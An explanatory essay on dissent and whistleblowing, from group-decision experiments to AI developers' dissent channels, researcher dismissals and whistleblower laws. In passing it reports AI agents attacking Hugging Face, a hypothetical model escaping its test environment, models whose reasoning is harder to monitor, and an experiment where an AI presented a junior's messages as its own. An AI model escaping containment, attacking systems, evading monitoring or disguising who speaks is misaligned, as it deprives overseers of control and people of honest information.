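Charlan Nemeth doubted that an assigned critic could do what a real one does. She describes two experiments on the question in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). In the first, four people sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much to pay an accident victim. Participants all favoured less than $150,000, and the messages they received came from a script. In some groups, one member argued for a much larger sum out of conviction (authentic dissent). In others, a member made exactly the same arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

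The participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the authentic dissenter had considered both sides fairly evenly, while those who had faced the devil's advocate had mostly thought of more reasons for their own position.

The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group either did not know the advocate's real opinion, knew that the advocate disagreed with the assigned position, or knew that the advocate believed it. After eight rounds of discussion about a management problem, participants wrote down as many solutions as they could. They produced more solutions, and more creative ones, after hearing the authentic dissenter than after hearing any of the advocates. The advocate's beliefs made no difference. Assigning someone to argue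 a view removed the benefit even when she sincerely held that view and the group knew it.

Nemeth's explanation is that people don't argue in earnest with someone who is playing a part, because they can't change that person's mind. A devil's advocate may also let the majority feel it has dealt with the other side. People at a launch meeting could give the advocate ten minutes, record that they had heard the objections, and end up more confident in the plan than before. The thoughts participants listed fit this explanation, though they don't show whether participants felt they had been fair.

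However, *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) cites reviews which concluded that devil's advocacy improves group decisions. A devil's advocate may well be better than no dissent but worse than a colleague who really disagrees. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) describes an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and real disagreement among members did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did.

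A team whose members all agree has no authentic dissenter to consult. Finchwood Capital, an investment firm, makes its staff spend several days writing a case against a purchase they have already decided on, and then answer questions about it. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Schlitz that this was about as close to authentic dissent as a group could get without a dissenter. She was judging one firm's practice, and her experiments did not test it.

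If a team already includes someone with doubts, making her the devil's advocate is probably a mistake. The role would protect her from resentment because colleagues would not take her objections personally, but her managers would also mistake her real objection to a release for part of the role.

### Dissenters who are wrong

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used decisions with a correct answer to test Nemeth's idea that even a mistaken dissenter improves a group's thinking. Groups of three had to choose the best of four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, which made a weaker candidate look best, and the group could identify the right one only by combining what its members knew.

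When all three members initially preferred the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups (7%) chose the right one. When they preferred different wrong candidates, 12 of 46 groups (26%) did. When members disagreed and one of them favoured the right candidate from the start, 26 of 42 groups (62%) did. Groups whose members disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for the others, and mentioned more of the information. One unanimous group picked its favourite without exchanging any information.

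Disagreement helped groups even when every member was wrong, though three quarters of those groups still chose badly. A 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus found no such benefit. Participants in both studies had equal power, and in the later one they knew that a best answer existed, which managers arguing about a launch usually don't know.

A company could apply this result by asking everyone at a launch review to write down a preferred release date before anyone speaks. Mara's ten managers would then have seen how many of them wanted to give her more time.

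### When an AI disagrees

A machine can take over the critic's role without putting anyone's career at risk. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, with 96 Koreans in 24 chat groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups discussed whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire, for 20 minutes each. The instructions steered seniors towards a safe choice and juniors towards a bold one, and juniors believed that their pay depended on the seniors' opinion of them.

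Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, a language model posted a counterargument of its own after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also write to the model privately, and it reworded these messages and posted them as its own. The seniors did not know about this. The juniors later rated their experience from 1 to 7:

| Juniors' average rating | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also relaying the junior's views |
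|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

After allowing for differences between individuals, Lee and colleagues estimate that relaying lowered juniors' psychological safety by 1.40 points and made them feel 0.96 points more marginalised. The AI's own counterarguments made them feel 0.53 points less marginalised and left their psychological safety unchanged. One junior said that with the machine disagreeing too, "I wasn't the only one who stood out".

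Seniors often dismissed what the AI posted. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This hardly mattered to juniors when the AI posted its own arguments, but it hurt when the AI posted theirs. Neither version gave juniors much power, as the groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time.

The paper also concludes that relaying increased participation, but the evidence is weak. Juniors sent no more messages than before. They typed about 709 characters instead of 578, a difference that was no longer statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons.

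*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports the same pattern. Its sample, groups, conditions and 80% figure match those of the longer paper, so the two almost certainly describe the same experiment, which nobody has yet replicated. Only twelve juniors used each version of the AI. Those who used the relay had more to do and had to wait for the AI's next turn, which may explain some of their discontent. The juniors were also defending an opinion the researchers had given them, and they were urging cautious superiors to take a risk, which is the opposite of what a safety-concerned minority wants.

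### Anonymity and credibility

Lee and Lee conclude that hiding who speaks is different from letting people be heard. A name exposes a dissenter to punishment, but it also tells listeners how much she knows and how often she has been right. In the earlier example, a warning from the more selective Mara raised the probability of a serious flaw from 5% to about 32%, while one from a colleague who objected to half of all safe releases raised it to about 9%. If the warning is anonymous and could equally well have come from either of them, the probability is

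(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 0.14

so anonymity costs Mara more than half of her credibility and gives some of it to her less careful colleague. But 14% is still far above the 2.5% at which the tests were worth their cost. A company that ignores anonymous warnings because they are less credible may therefore be making an expensive mistake. Anonymity also costs less when the warning comes with a log file that anybody can check.

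An intermediary can restore some of the credibility that a warning loses by being anonymous. A trusted colleague who knows who wrote it can tell managers that it comes from an evaluator who has access to the model and was right in three of her last five warnings. In a team of four, though, that description would identify her. An anonymous dissenter who turns out to be right also gains no credibility for her next warning unless she then gives her name.

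### Differing opinions at a nuclear regulator

The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a procedure for employees who think the agency has made a technical mistake. The NRC (2015) defines a differing professional opinion as a "conscientious expression of a judgment or position" that departs from an established staff view, agency practice or management decision. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes resolution mechanisms like this one, which are supposed to settle the dispute, from reporting mechanisms, which mainly let leaders know that somebody disagrees.

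The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects employees to talk to their supervisor first. If they object to a draft, they can formally refuse to concur with it. Once the agency has taken a position, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion, according to an NRC poster on the two routes. A manager then convenes a panel of three, ideally specialists outside the employee's chain of command, and the employee can suggest one of them. The panel investigates and reports to a senior manager, who decides and gives reasons in writing. The employee can appeal to a higher official. An employee who wants to remain anonymous can have a surrogate present the case.

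One case shows how long the process can take. On 6 October 2008, an NRC employee objected to how the agency was closing an old safety issue about debris that might block a reactor's emergency cooling. According to the NRC, it accepted the filing the same day and had a panel by 4 November. Documents it released later (NRC, 2010) show that an appeal was under way in July 2009, nine months after the filing, by which time an AI developer might have released two new models.

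In September 2000 the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* found that only one of seven offices had kept to the suggested timetable for the simpler cases, and that other cases had stayed open for years. Staff also strongly believed that filing would harm their careers, and saw many of their managers' actions as retaliation. This belief kept people from filing, though it does not prove that managers retaliated.

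The agency revised the rules in 2004, after an NRC panel reviewed the process. The NRC (2023) added new time limits and a faster route for some disputes. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) still recommended faster decisions. It also recommended ways to settle disputes without escalating them, and responses in proportion to each issue's importance for safety.

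A dissenter can get a full hearing and still lose. When an emergency generator exploded at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, the licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days without it. The NRC extended this to 21 days and then to 62, and staff filed differing professional opinions against the extensions. Lochbaum (2017), a critic of the agency, subtitled his account of what followed, *NRC's Decision Making*, "18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong". Whoever was right about the generator, a panel that needs several months to review a dissent cannot affect a permission that expires after 62 days.

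The procedure probably does more to get an objection considered than to improve the objector's reputation. Specialists have to examine her argument, and a senior manager has to answer it, even if they think she is a nuisance. Her colleagues may still think of her as someone who files complaints.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

American diplomats have had a Dissent Channel since 1971, when the State Department was divided over the Vietnam War. Under the department's longstanding rules, an employee can send a message disagreeing with a foreign policy to the Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary of State's in-house advisers, without a supervisor's approval. The staff pass it to the department's leaders, acknowledge it within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. No independent panel examines the argument and the employee cannot appeal,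 so the channel is closer to a reporting mechanism than to an independent review.

This suits disputes about policy, which a panel of experts could hardly settle. In 2016, 51 diplomats used the channel to call for military strikes against the Syrian government, but President Obama did not order them. In July 2021, 23 officials at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could soon collapse and urged a faster evacuation. The Taliban took Kabul a month later. The department's leaders had read the warning and said they were already preparing an evacuation, so the warning's effect is hard to judge.

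The channel's rules forbid reprisals, but they cannot make superiors welcome dissent. When about a thousand people signed a message against President Trump's travel ban in January 2017, his press secretary said that they should "either get with the program or they can go". In the channel's first year, Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, sent a telegram protesting his government's silence about mass killings in East Pakistan. The Nixon administration recalled him from his post, although his peers in the diplomats' professional association gave him an award.

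### An objection to a release

An AI developer could combine the NRC's panel with much shorter deadlines. Suppose Mara finds that a model left its test environment in 2 of 500 attempts, and the company plans to release it in 20 working days. Her manager thinks a badly configured tool caused both escapes. The procedure might run as follows:

1. On day 1 Mara files a two-page objection with the logs, the threshold she had set before testing, and what would satisfy her, either ten more days of tests or a release without the feature that lets the model run code. A coordinator checks only that she is objecting to a specific decision and has given her evidence.
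2. By day 3 the company has a panel of three. Mara chooses one member from a list of qualified staff, the product team chooses another, and those two choose the chair. None of them reports to her manager.
3. By day 8 the panel has made 2,000 further attempts and seen six escapes. Four of them disappear when the tool is set up correctly, and two do not. The panel recommends leaving out the feature for now.
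4. By day 10 the chief executive has to accept the recommendation or answer each finding in writing. He answers that one escape in 1,000 attempts is tolerable, because customers' systems have a second barrier. Everybody who attended the launch meeting receives his reply.
5. On day 12 Mara appeals to the board's safety committee on the ground that nobody has tested the second barrier. The committee has three days to decide, and it orders the test.

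If someone misses a deadline, the feature stays switched off. Without such a rule, managers could defeat any objection by answering it after the launch. Each objection takes the panel 15 working days of staff time, which costs $60,000 at $4,000 a day. A two-week delay costs $10 million, enough to hear more than 160 objections. To prevent abuse, the coordinator could send back any filing that repeats a settled objection without new evidence.

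In this example Mara and her manager were each partly right, which they might never have learned by arguing. The chief executive's reply shows her colleagues that he thinks she deserves an answer, which increases the validity of her objection. The file records which of her claims the panel confirmed, so her reputation no longer depends on what people remember.

A hearing can also pacify people without changing the decision. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students thought a work target was fairer if they could comment on it, even when the experimenter had already set it and their comments could not change it. To give staff better grounds for trusting its procedure, a company could publish how many objections they filed each year and how many changed a decision.

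Some dangers require action before a panel can meet. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an emergency pause that would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run through a single contact person. The staff member would have to justify the pause within about an hour, and a longer one would need more senior approval. Toyota's assembly workers can similarly stop production by pulling a cord. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone could use this power for sabotage, which is one reason to keep the first pause short. The rule would also let a junior engineer act without first having to persuade anyone, when she has the least standing and time to do so.

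### The channels AI developers have published

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in 2024. Employees can use it to report suspected violations of the law or company policy, including anonymously through a hotline. The April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework directs concerns about breaches of the framework to the same policy. Under Anthropic's May 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer about possible breaches of that policy.

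Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to have an anonymous internal channel for warnings of catastrophic danger or of violations of the law. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to its directors. The law guarantees this channel only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Other employees, such as recruiters or sales managers, can use it only if the company lets them.

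These channels mostly serve people who think somebody has broken a rule. Mara's objection is different because her managers may be making a mistake without breaking any rule. Someone who investigates it as misconduct will find none and close the case, and her managers may resent what looks like an accusation. The published policies also don't promise an independent technical panel, a reasoned reply to the argument or an appeal on its merits, all of which the NRC offers.

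Companies may handle such disagreements well in private. Staff at Anthropic argue about the company's direction in open chats, and a researcher who can persuade a colleague informally doesn't need a panel. But informal argument works best for people who already have standing. A new evaluator who doesn't know whom to approach would gain more from a published procedure, particularly if respected colleagues had used it first.

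## Protection from retaliation, and the line between dissent and breach of trust

An employee is unlikely to use even the best dissent procedure if she expects to lose her job for it. Retaliation means punishing someone for raising a concern, for example by dismissal, demotion or loss of pay. But a dissenter often has to refer to company secrets to make her case, so her employer may see a leak in a conversation she considers dissent. If the company dismisses her for it, the two sides will disagree about whether this was retaliation or ordinary discipline.

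### Five ways to disagree

Suppose Mara has logs that show a model leaving its test environment. She could object at the launch meeting. She could write online that the industry is moving too fast, without mentioning the model. She could discuss the logs with an outside evaluator at her manager's request. She could send them to a journalist, or report them to a government body with the power to investigate.

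Colleagues will probably accept an objection raised at a meeting more readily than other forms of dissent, because it keeps the dispute inside the company. But it has little legal protection. Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason or none. An employee who objects that a launch date is too early gains special protection only if she is reporting a violation of the law or a danger that a statute lists.

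Stating opinions publicly is also legally risky for employees, since the American constitution stops the government, but not private employers, from punishing speech. California does forbid employers to control their employees' political activities, which might protect someone who signs an open letter asking for regulation. In practice, AI developers have tolerated a lot of frank public comment from employees. Mikita Balesni wrote publicly, while working at OpenAI, that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. thezvi reproduces both posts.

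Contact with outside experts is legitimate within the limits the company has authorised, but those limits can be unclear. A manager who tells an employee to "help the evaluators" may mean only that she can discuss one report, while the employee thinks she can answer any question they ask. They may not discover the misunderstanding until something leaks.

Giving confidential material to a journalist usually breaks the employee's contract and may break trade-secret law. Colleagues also have reason to resent a leak, because it can help competitors and puts everyone who knew the secret under suspicion. Reporting the same material to an authority is much safer legally. A 2016 federal law protects people from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. Colleagues may not distinguish between the two kinds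 of disclosure. A team in a hurry can see a letter to the attorney general as more disloyal than an angry post online, even though the letter has more legal protection.

### Promises never to criticise

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk. After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the promise.

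Such agreements also mislead people who have not signed them. When researchers leave a company without criticising it, their silence is very little evidence that they were fairly content if each would have lost a great deal of money by complaining. OpenAI's agreement even forbade people to mention that it existed, so colleagues who noticed the silence had no way of knowing that those who left had a financial reason for it.

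The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024, which Kokotajlo helped organise, was a response to this experience. About half of its thirteen signatories stayed anonymous, and the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles, as VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reported. Companies would not enforce agreements that bar criticism about risks. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They would let staff criticise them openly as long as trade secrets were protected. And they would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

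The last principle would make some leaks legitimate. An executive could object that it lets the leaker decide when a process has failed, and that an engineer may think it has whenever she loses the argument. The signatories partly met this objection by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if the company had one, but they did not say who should judge whether it was adequate.

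A similar promise came to light at Google DeepMind in October 2026. Andreas Kirsch, who had just left over Google's military work, published a clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024, which he said "forbids any criticism forever". Some current staff in Britain then found the same clause in their own contracts. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that on 30 October an executive said Google would not enforce the clause against people who left. By 3 November the company had removed the lifelong part for new employees but left existing contracts unchanged.

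British law already voids any such term where it would stop a worker from making a legally protected disclosure. One employee doubted that Google could enforce the clause but thought it would intimidate people anyway. That is plausible, because an employee can avoid any risk by staying silent but would have to consult a lawyer or risk a lawsuit to find out whether the clause is valid.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

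In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted at the time that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the Superalignment team, later said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers for feedback, after checking it for anything sensitive.

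He also said that he had earlier written a memo arguing that OpenAI did too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, and that he sent it to members of the board after a security incident. The company gave him a formal warning for this. When it dismissed him some months later, he says, he learned that the memo was why he was fired rather than warned again. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* discusses this account. An OpenAI spokeswoman has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

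If Aschenbrenner is right, OpenAI had two reasons for firing him, one of which it could defend. A company may discipline an employee for showing internal documents to outsiders. That discipline becomes retaliation if the company would have only warned a less troublesome employee for the same thing. To judge this, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI treated others who shared documents, and companies rarely publish that.

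### Three researchers and an outside expert

The same questions arose again on 1 October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on monitoring an AI model's "chain of thought", the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. People who read these steps can sometimes see that a model is planning something it should not do. Some newer designs could let a model reason longer while writing less, which might make it more capable but harder to monitor.

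According to Hindustan Times, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid this change. Balesni sent colleagues at OpenAI a link to it, and by August he and others there had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed this with a board member and a senior executive, and that after OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, he shared a version with him that left out company secrets.

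Korbak was the technical contact for METR's inquiry into how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs, and Korbak says they communicated through both OpenAI's messaging system and Signal, an encrypted app. Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing down the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

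Greenblatt was therefore an outside critic with a proposal about OpenAI's future models while also helping with an investigation that the company had agreed to. An employee could have had permission to discuss one of these subjects with him but not the other.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused", though he too was worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks the company told staff it was investigating a leak.

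Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see their chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

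### What each side says

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni says he was told on his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean that the company suspected him of leaking.

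Wang says she heard that she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. OpenAI had once given her access for recruiting, and she says she asked to have it removed nearly a year before her dismissal. She says that in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it immediately and told nobody else what was in it. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what the company did object to.

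All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source for The Information's article. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter. It was addressed to OpenAI's directors and safety bodies, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that they had "acted in line with OpenAI's mission and within the working norms of the time", as quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They urged the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to keep its models monitorable, and to protect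 open discussion between its own researchers and others. They also wanted clear rules for talking to outside organisations.

OpenAI replied the next day that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", and that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It promised to continue forgiving good-faith mistakes and agreed with the letter about monitoring. OpenAI told NPR (in a report carried by KJZZ) that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The Associated Press (2026) noted that the company did not give more specifics.

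Critics find this unconvincing. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that the company's reasons look like pretexts because they were weak and differed for each person, yet the company gave them all at the same hour. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI had signed the White House accord, which promised access for independent evaluators. Koch and two colleagues (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, complain that the company then dismissed people for allegedly sharing information with such evaluators.

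These points carry some weight, but they have innocent explanations. One investigation can uncover different violations by different people. A promise to give evaluators access on agreed terms does not let each employee choose what to tell them and through which app. OpenAI may be saying little to protect the former employees' privacy or to avoid a lawsuit. thezvi sides with the researchers but grants that the company could have legal, ethical and practical reasons for its silence.

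### Why motive is hard to prove

It seems suspicious that all three were critics. How suspicious it should seem depends on where the investigators were looking. Imagine a company with 1,000 employees, of whom 130 openly criticise its approach to safety. If it dismissed three people at random, the chance that all three would be critics is about 0.2%. But suppose it investigates a leak to outside safety researchers, and only 40 employees regularly talk to such people. Safety-minded staff do most of this talking, so 30 of the 40 are critics. The chance that three people chosen at random from the 40 are all critics is

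(30/40) × (29/39) × (28/38) ≈ 0.41

so a company that paid no attention to anybody's opinions would still get this result about two times in five. The calculation doesn't clear OpenAI, since a company that wanted to get rid of its critics could start a leak investigation as an excuse. It does mean that the identity of the three is weak evidence either way.

Timing is weak evidence of retaliation for similar reasons. When someone objects often, her dismissal will usually come soon after an objection, whatever the cause. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, which she denies.

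The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated any employees who had never criticised it but had also used Signal with outsiders or opened an executive's email. The claim of retaliation would be strong if the company had only warned them, and weak if it had dismissed them too. The investigators questioned other people besides the three, so OpenAI presumably knows a good deal about this, but nobody outside does. The public also doesn't know who talked to The Information, what the additional breach of trust was, or whether a written policy covered it. The disappearing messages could have shown whether the researchers leaked anything, but neither side has them now.

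The dismissals may also have happened without any plan. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni as saying that part of him wished it had been "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep" after a difficult summer. In that case, the dismissals would have been unjust but not retaliatory, because the managers would have sincerely believed something false about a leak.

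### How one dismissal silences others

Employees at OpenAI can change their behaviour without settling the dispute. Suppose an engineer's job is worth $3 million to her over the next few years, including shares she has yet to earn, and an outside evaluator asks her an awkward question. If she thinks an honest answer has a one in a thousand chance of losing her the job, her expected loss is $3,000, and she may well answer. If three colleagues lose their jobs and she raises her estimate to one in fifty, her expected loss rises to $60,000.

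She can reach that estimate without believing that OpenAI punished anybody for dissent. It is enough that the company dismissed people for breaking a rule about outsiders and she doesn't know what the rule was. If OpenAI had announced that it would dismiss anyone who used Signal for work, its staff could have deleted the app and gone on talking to METR through approved channels. When staff don't know the rule, the only sure way to comply is to avoid outsiders altogether. So a company that dismisses people for good reasons can still silence others, and saying that it welcomes criticism will do little to help until they know what the rule is.

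Korbak's report that former colleagues were frightened is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute, and those who were not afraid had less reason to call him. A company could measure the effect of a dismissal by comparing how many concerns its staff raised, and how often they spoke to evaluators, in the three months before and the three months after.

In November OpenAI did set some rules, in agreements with four outside organisations that would assess its safety work from within the company. METR was one of them, so the dismissals did not end that relationship, though the three had feared they might. For at least one of the others, Apollo Research, the rules let assessors talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell the company before having a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces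 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

An approved employee no longer has to guess whether she is allowed to talk to the assessors. Employees who are not on the list, however, can no longer raise concerns with these assessors in confidence. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people, but that does not help an employee who wants nobody at the company to know she has a concern.

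California sued OpenAI that month, citing 80 incidents that it said showed a loss of control. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, also accused the company of having a culture that put growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Proving that accusation would not establish why the company dismissed three particular people.

### Three laws compared

Legislators have tried to make retaliation easier to prove. California's SB 53 is in force, while the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a bill. In the European Union, a 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, since August 2026.

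| | SB 53 (California) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Whistleblower directive (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's own safety rules | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond properly to a specific danger | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws |
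| Whom they can tell | The attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | Federal authorities, Congress, a superior, or a colleague who can deal with the problem | The employer or an authority, and in some cases the public |
| Who must prove what | The employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment; the company must then show that it would have acted anyway | Usually the same two steps in federal laws of this kind | The employee shows a report and a punishment; the employer must then justify the punishment |

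SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. Large developers must also run the anonymous internal channel described earlier.

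Critics think legislators weakened the law shortly before passing it. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and removed safeguards that critics had wanted. Earlier drafts had also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. The final wording leaves out a pretraining engineer such as Jacob Coxon, unless assessing risks is part of his job. An older California law still protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, but many of the dangers that worry safety researchers involve nothing illegal.

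The law's division of the burden of proof helps employees more. Suppose a judge thinks it 60% likely that an engineer's warning contributed to her dismissal, and also 60% likely that the company would have dismissed her without it. She would win under SB 53, though she would lose an ordinary lawsuit, where she would have to show that the warning probably made the difference. SB 53 requires her to show only that the warning more likely than not contributed, while the company must prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, and 60% is too low for that. She also would not have to show that anyone meant to punish her if courts follow the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Murray v. UBS*, which concerned a similar federal law for listed companies.

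### The October dismissals under each law

Assuming the three worked in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, SB 53 would probably have covered Korbak and Balesni, because their jobs dealt with risk. Whether it would have covered Wang is less certain, because a programme manager on a safety team may organise work on risks without assessing them.

They would then have needed a protected report. Balesni raised the danger of opaque models with an executive and a director, and Korbak told colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Balesni could argue that a model nobody can monitor might evade its developer's control. OpenAI could answer that this was a research dispute and that he had reported no "specific and substantial" danger. Korbak's complaint about METR's access is even harder to fit into the definition.

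SB 53 does not cover what Korbak and Balesni told METR, Redwood or Greenblatt, because an outside evaluator is neither an authority nor a superior. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak only because of how he communicated with METR, as he says the company told him, the law would not help him, even if he was doing what his job required. To win, he or Balesni would have to show that an internal warning contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to produce the investigation it has so far kept private and show that it would have dismissed an uncritical employee for the same conduct.

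The federal bill would cover more people and more kinds of danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. It was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Wang's job title would not matter under this bill, though her report would still have to qualify. Balesni might find it easier to argue that the company failed to respond to a danger than to show a catastrophic risk as California defines it. But the bill does not protect conversations with private evaluators either.

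The bill would have fit Aschenbrenner's case better. His memo warned that outsiders could steal OpenAI's secrets, which is close to the bill's definition of a security vulnerability, and he sent it to people who could act on it. He also says the company told him that the memo was why he was fired rather than warned. If he could prove that conversation took place, he would have had unusually direct evidence that the memo was a contributing factor in his dismissal.

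The European rules are the most favourable to the employees they cover. The European Commission's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports through an encrypted website since November 2025. If a worker reports a breach of the AI Act and is then dismissed, the court presumes that the dismissal was retaliation until the employer shows otherwise. The directive also protects people who go public, for instance if they have reported a breach and nobody has acted on it within three months.

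These protections work through the employment law of the member states, so they would hardly have applied to a dismissal in San Francisco. An engineer in OpenAI's Dublin office could rely on them if she had reported a breach. Designing a model that is harder to monitor does not clearly breach the AI Act, and a chat with Greenblatt would not have counted as a report to an authority.

British whistleblowing law already covers dangers to health and safety. Workers who go to a regulator must meet a higher standard than those who report internally. They must reasonably believe that their information is "substantially true" (Withers, *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law*, 2026). The government is considering whether to drop this requirement and whether to mention AI risks explicitly in the law. Its consultation runs until 8 January 2027 (Littler Mendelson, *UK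 Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform*, 2026).

Under any of these laws, Korbak could therefore have complained safely to the attorney general or the AI Office about something he believed was illegal, but not to the evaluators his employer had asked him to help. Lawmakers could close this gap by adding accredited evaluators to the list of people an employee may tell. Companies would object that evaluators also work for their competitors, so such a law would need strict rules about what evaluators could do with a company's secrets.

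### Safe and respected

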